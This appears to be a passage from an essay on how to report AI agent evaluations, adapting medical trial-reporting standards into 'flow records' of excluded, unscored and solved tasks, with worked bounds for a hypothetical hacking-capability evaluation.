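
In the harder of two conditions, where the relevant review was hidden, agents submitted answers in only 117 of 160 runs, so the other 27% automatically scored zero. The agents' ranking changed when Gumus doubled the message limit, so the original ranking reflected that limit as well as their skill at weighing medical evidence.

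### A flow record for 60 hacking tasks

A hypothetical evaluation of a hacking agent shows what a flow record could look like. The evaluator plans 60 tasks in three groups of 20, gives the agent one attempt at each, and allows one retry after a crash.

| Stage | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Excluded: needs the live internet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
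| Excluded: needs a web browser | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Excluded: licence problem | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Excluded: reference solution fails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Started | 18 | 17 | 15 | 50 |
| Unscored: container crashed twice | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unscored: grader crashed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unscored: safety classifier ended the run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Scored | 18 | 16 | 11 | 45 |
| Solved | 12 | 5 | 1 | 18 |

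All the main figures follow from the last column.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 45/60 | 75% |
| Runnable-task rate | 18/45 | 40% |
| Full-set rate, which is also the lower bound | 18/60 | 30% |
| Upper bound | (18 + 15)/60 | 55% |

Suppose the developer will rule out a dangerous capability if the agent's true rate is below 50%. The developer can't yet rule it out, because the upper bound is 55%, even though the agent's rate on the runnable tasks is 40%. If the evaluator got four of the 15 missing tasks working and the agent failed them all, the upper bound would fall to 48%. Adding a browser may be a good place to begin, since the record shows that it would make three of the missing tasks available at once.

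The columns serve the same purpose as CONSORT's comparison between patients with and without results. Nine of the 15 missing tasks are hard and only two are easy, so the 40% is probably too high. Weighting the three groups equally gives 36%.

A record that covers several models also needs a column for each model. The ten excluded tasks should be the same for every model tested in the same harness, but the five unscored tasks could differ.

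### Several attempts at each task

Counting tasks is not enough if the agent gets more than one attempt at each. Suppose the evaluator had given the agent three attempts at each of the 50 tasks that started, counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, and ended up with the same totals. Suppose also that on four of the 27 tasks the agent failed, two attempts failed and the third crashed.

Those four tasks have scores, so they don't reduce coverage. But each one's lost attempt might have succeeded, which would make the task count as solved. Their outcomes are therefore unknown, and the upper bound rises from 55% to 62% (37 out of 60). A task with one success and two lost attempts already counts as solved, so the lost attempts can't change its result.

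An evaluator should report attempts as well as tasks, including how many unsolved tasks are missing at least one attempt. A task's pass@1 score is an average over its attempts, so the bounds should account for each lost attempt separately.

### Fixing the task list in advance

A flow record can fail to show selection even when its counts add up. If the evaluator writes the list of 60 tasks after seeing which ones ran smoothly, the record will show 100% coverage and no exclusions.

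Medical researchers guard against this by publishing the trial's protocol. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guide for protocols, covers how to define in advance which patients each analysis will include. Under CONSORT, the trial report should then state where readers can find the protocol and what changed after the trial began.

An AI evaluator who can't publish a task list can publish a hash of it before the first run. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the string. The evaluator could later show the list to an auditor, who would recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the list. Gumus used hashes to freeze 52 answers before any physician graded them.

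This proves only that the list existed at a certain time. The evaluator could have tried the tasks privately beforehand, or prepared hashes of several lists and mentioned only the most convenient one. The auditor would need access to the harness's logs to rule out private trials, and a public register of planned evaluations would make it harder to choose among several lists.

### Retries and late exclusions

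Every model should get the same number of retries for the same kinds of fault. If a fifth of all runs crash at random, coverage will be about 80% with no retries and about 99% with two. An evaluator who keeps rerunning the company's new model but gives older models a single chance will report differences in coverage that have nothing to do with the models. The record should also include the number of retries used, since a model that needed 30 to achieve full coverage did not have the same test as one that needed none.

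The safest time to exclude a task is before any model has tried it. In their test of tool efficiency, Liu and colleagues checked that the harness's tools were sufficient for all 191 tasks and replayed a reference solution for each one. The grader needs to be checked separately, because working reference solutions did not reveal the faulty graders in AOS-Bench.

Some faults will appear only later. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that analysts who know which treatment patients received can introduce bias when they decide whom to remove. An evaluator can reduce this risk by having someone decide which tasks to exclude from an error log that omits the model's name and score. This works for a crashed container but less well for a task that might be unfair, because judging fairness often means reading the agent's attempt. In that case, the evaluator should at least apply the same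 decision to every model.

Checking only the failed tasks for faults also biases the result. Suppose the evaluator reviews the agent's 27 failures, finds six broken tasks and drops them. The runnable-task rate rises from 40% to 46% (18 out of 39). A similar review of the 18 successes might find three tasks whose graders accept bad work. Dropping those as well would lower the rate to 42% (15 out of 36). Evaluators who can't review every task should sample both successes and failures.

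### Naming the missing tasks

Readers comparing two reports need task names as well as counts, so they can see which tasks the models share. Names would also have helped explain why the number of hacking tasks in the text of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 didn't match the number in its charts.

The evaluator should print a line for exclusions even when the number is zero. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian et al., 2025) tested whether 16 language models could find omissions in 150 trial reports. The models did badly, mostly because they treated missing information as irrelevant. For example, if a report did not mention changes to the trial, they concluded that the checklist item on changes did not apply. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better, but human readers can make the same mistake. If a model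 report does not mention exclusions, there may have been none, or the developer may not have reported them.

### Cost

Compiling the record should take little work, because the harness has to track which tasks it started and scored. Gumus, who worked alone and ran every model on one laptop, fully reported exclusions, missing answers and their treatment. A large developer has many more tests to document. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies prepare model reports on tight commercial schedules, and supply a three-page template to save time. A flow record would add perhaps half a page per test.

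Repairing the missing tasks takes much more work, but the record can be complete without it. In the invented evaluation, the developer could leave all 15 tasks unrun and publish a range of 30% to 55%, though it would have to accept that the test can't rule out a rate of 50%.

### Sensitive tasks

A developer may have good reasons not to publish the details of a task about attacking a power grid. Publishing task counts and general reasons for exclusion, such as "needs a browser", rarely reveals much. Naming tasks from a public benchmark reveals almost nothing, since anyone can already read them.

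For private tests, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that body in the model report. The same arrangement would work for task names. That body could confirm the task counts, check that two reports used the same tasks, and describe the missing tasks in general terms.

A hash alone would not keep the names secret. If an evaluator drops five tasks from a public set of 40, there are only 658,008 possible lists of missing tasks. A computer could hash them all in seconds and find the match. To prevent this, the evaluator can add a long random string to the list before hashing it and give the string only to the auditor.

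### Defective tasks in the denominator

Keeping a task that nobody could solve in the count seems unfair. A defective task lowers the full-set rate, and it raises the upper bound by allowing for a success that can't happen. In the invented evaluation, the reference solution fails on two tasks. Removing them would change the range from 30% to 55% into 31% to 53%.

The objection holds for tasks with a confirmed defect. But a failed reference solution doesn't prove the task is defective, because the harness may lack something the solution needs. If the solution works in another harness, the task belongs in the count. The evaluator should remove a defective task for every model, give the reason, and report the result with and without it.

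A report can leave a task out of the denominator and still list it. CONSORT has a similar rule for patients found after randomisation to have been ineligible. Researchers may leave these patients out of an analysis but must still show them in the flow diagram.

### Records that are complete but wrong

Schulz and colleagues warned that a checklist might encourage some authors to report what the guideline asks for instead of what they did. An AI developer could likewise write that it fixed the task list in advance when it had not. The record would probably be wrong by accident more often. For example, a flow record of AOS-Bench made before anyone found its false zeros would have counted those zeros as scored tasks.

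CONSORT and STREAM concern the quality of reporting, not of the research itself, and Schulz and colleagues advise against using the CONSORT checklist to score the quality of trials. Similarly, a flow record shows how many tasks have scores, but someone still has to check whether the scores are right.

An auditor can do this by reading a random sample of the failed runs. Suppose three of the 27 failures in the invented evaluation are false zeros that a careful reader would recognise. Reading five transcripts would give the auditor a 47% chance of finding at least one, and reading 15 would give a 92% chance. With only 27 failures, the auditor might as well read them all.
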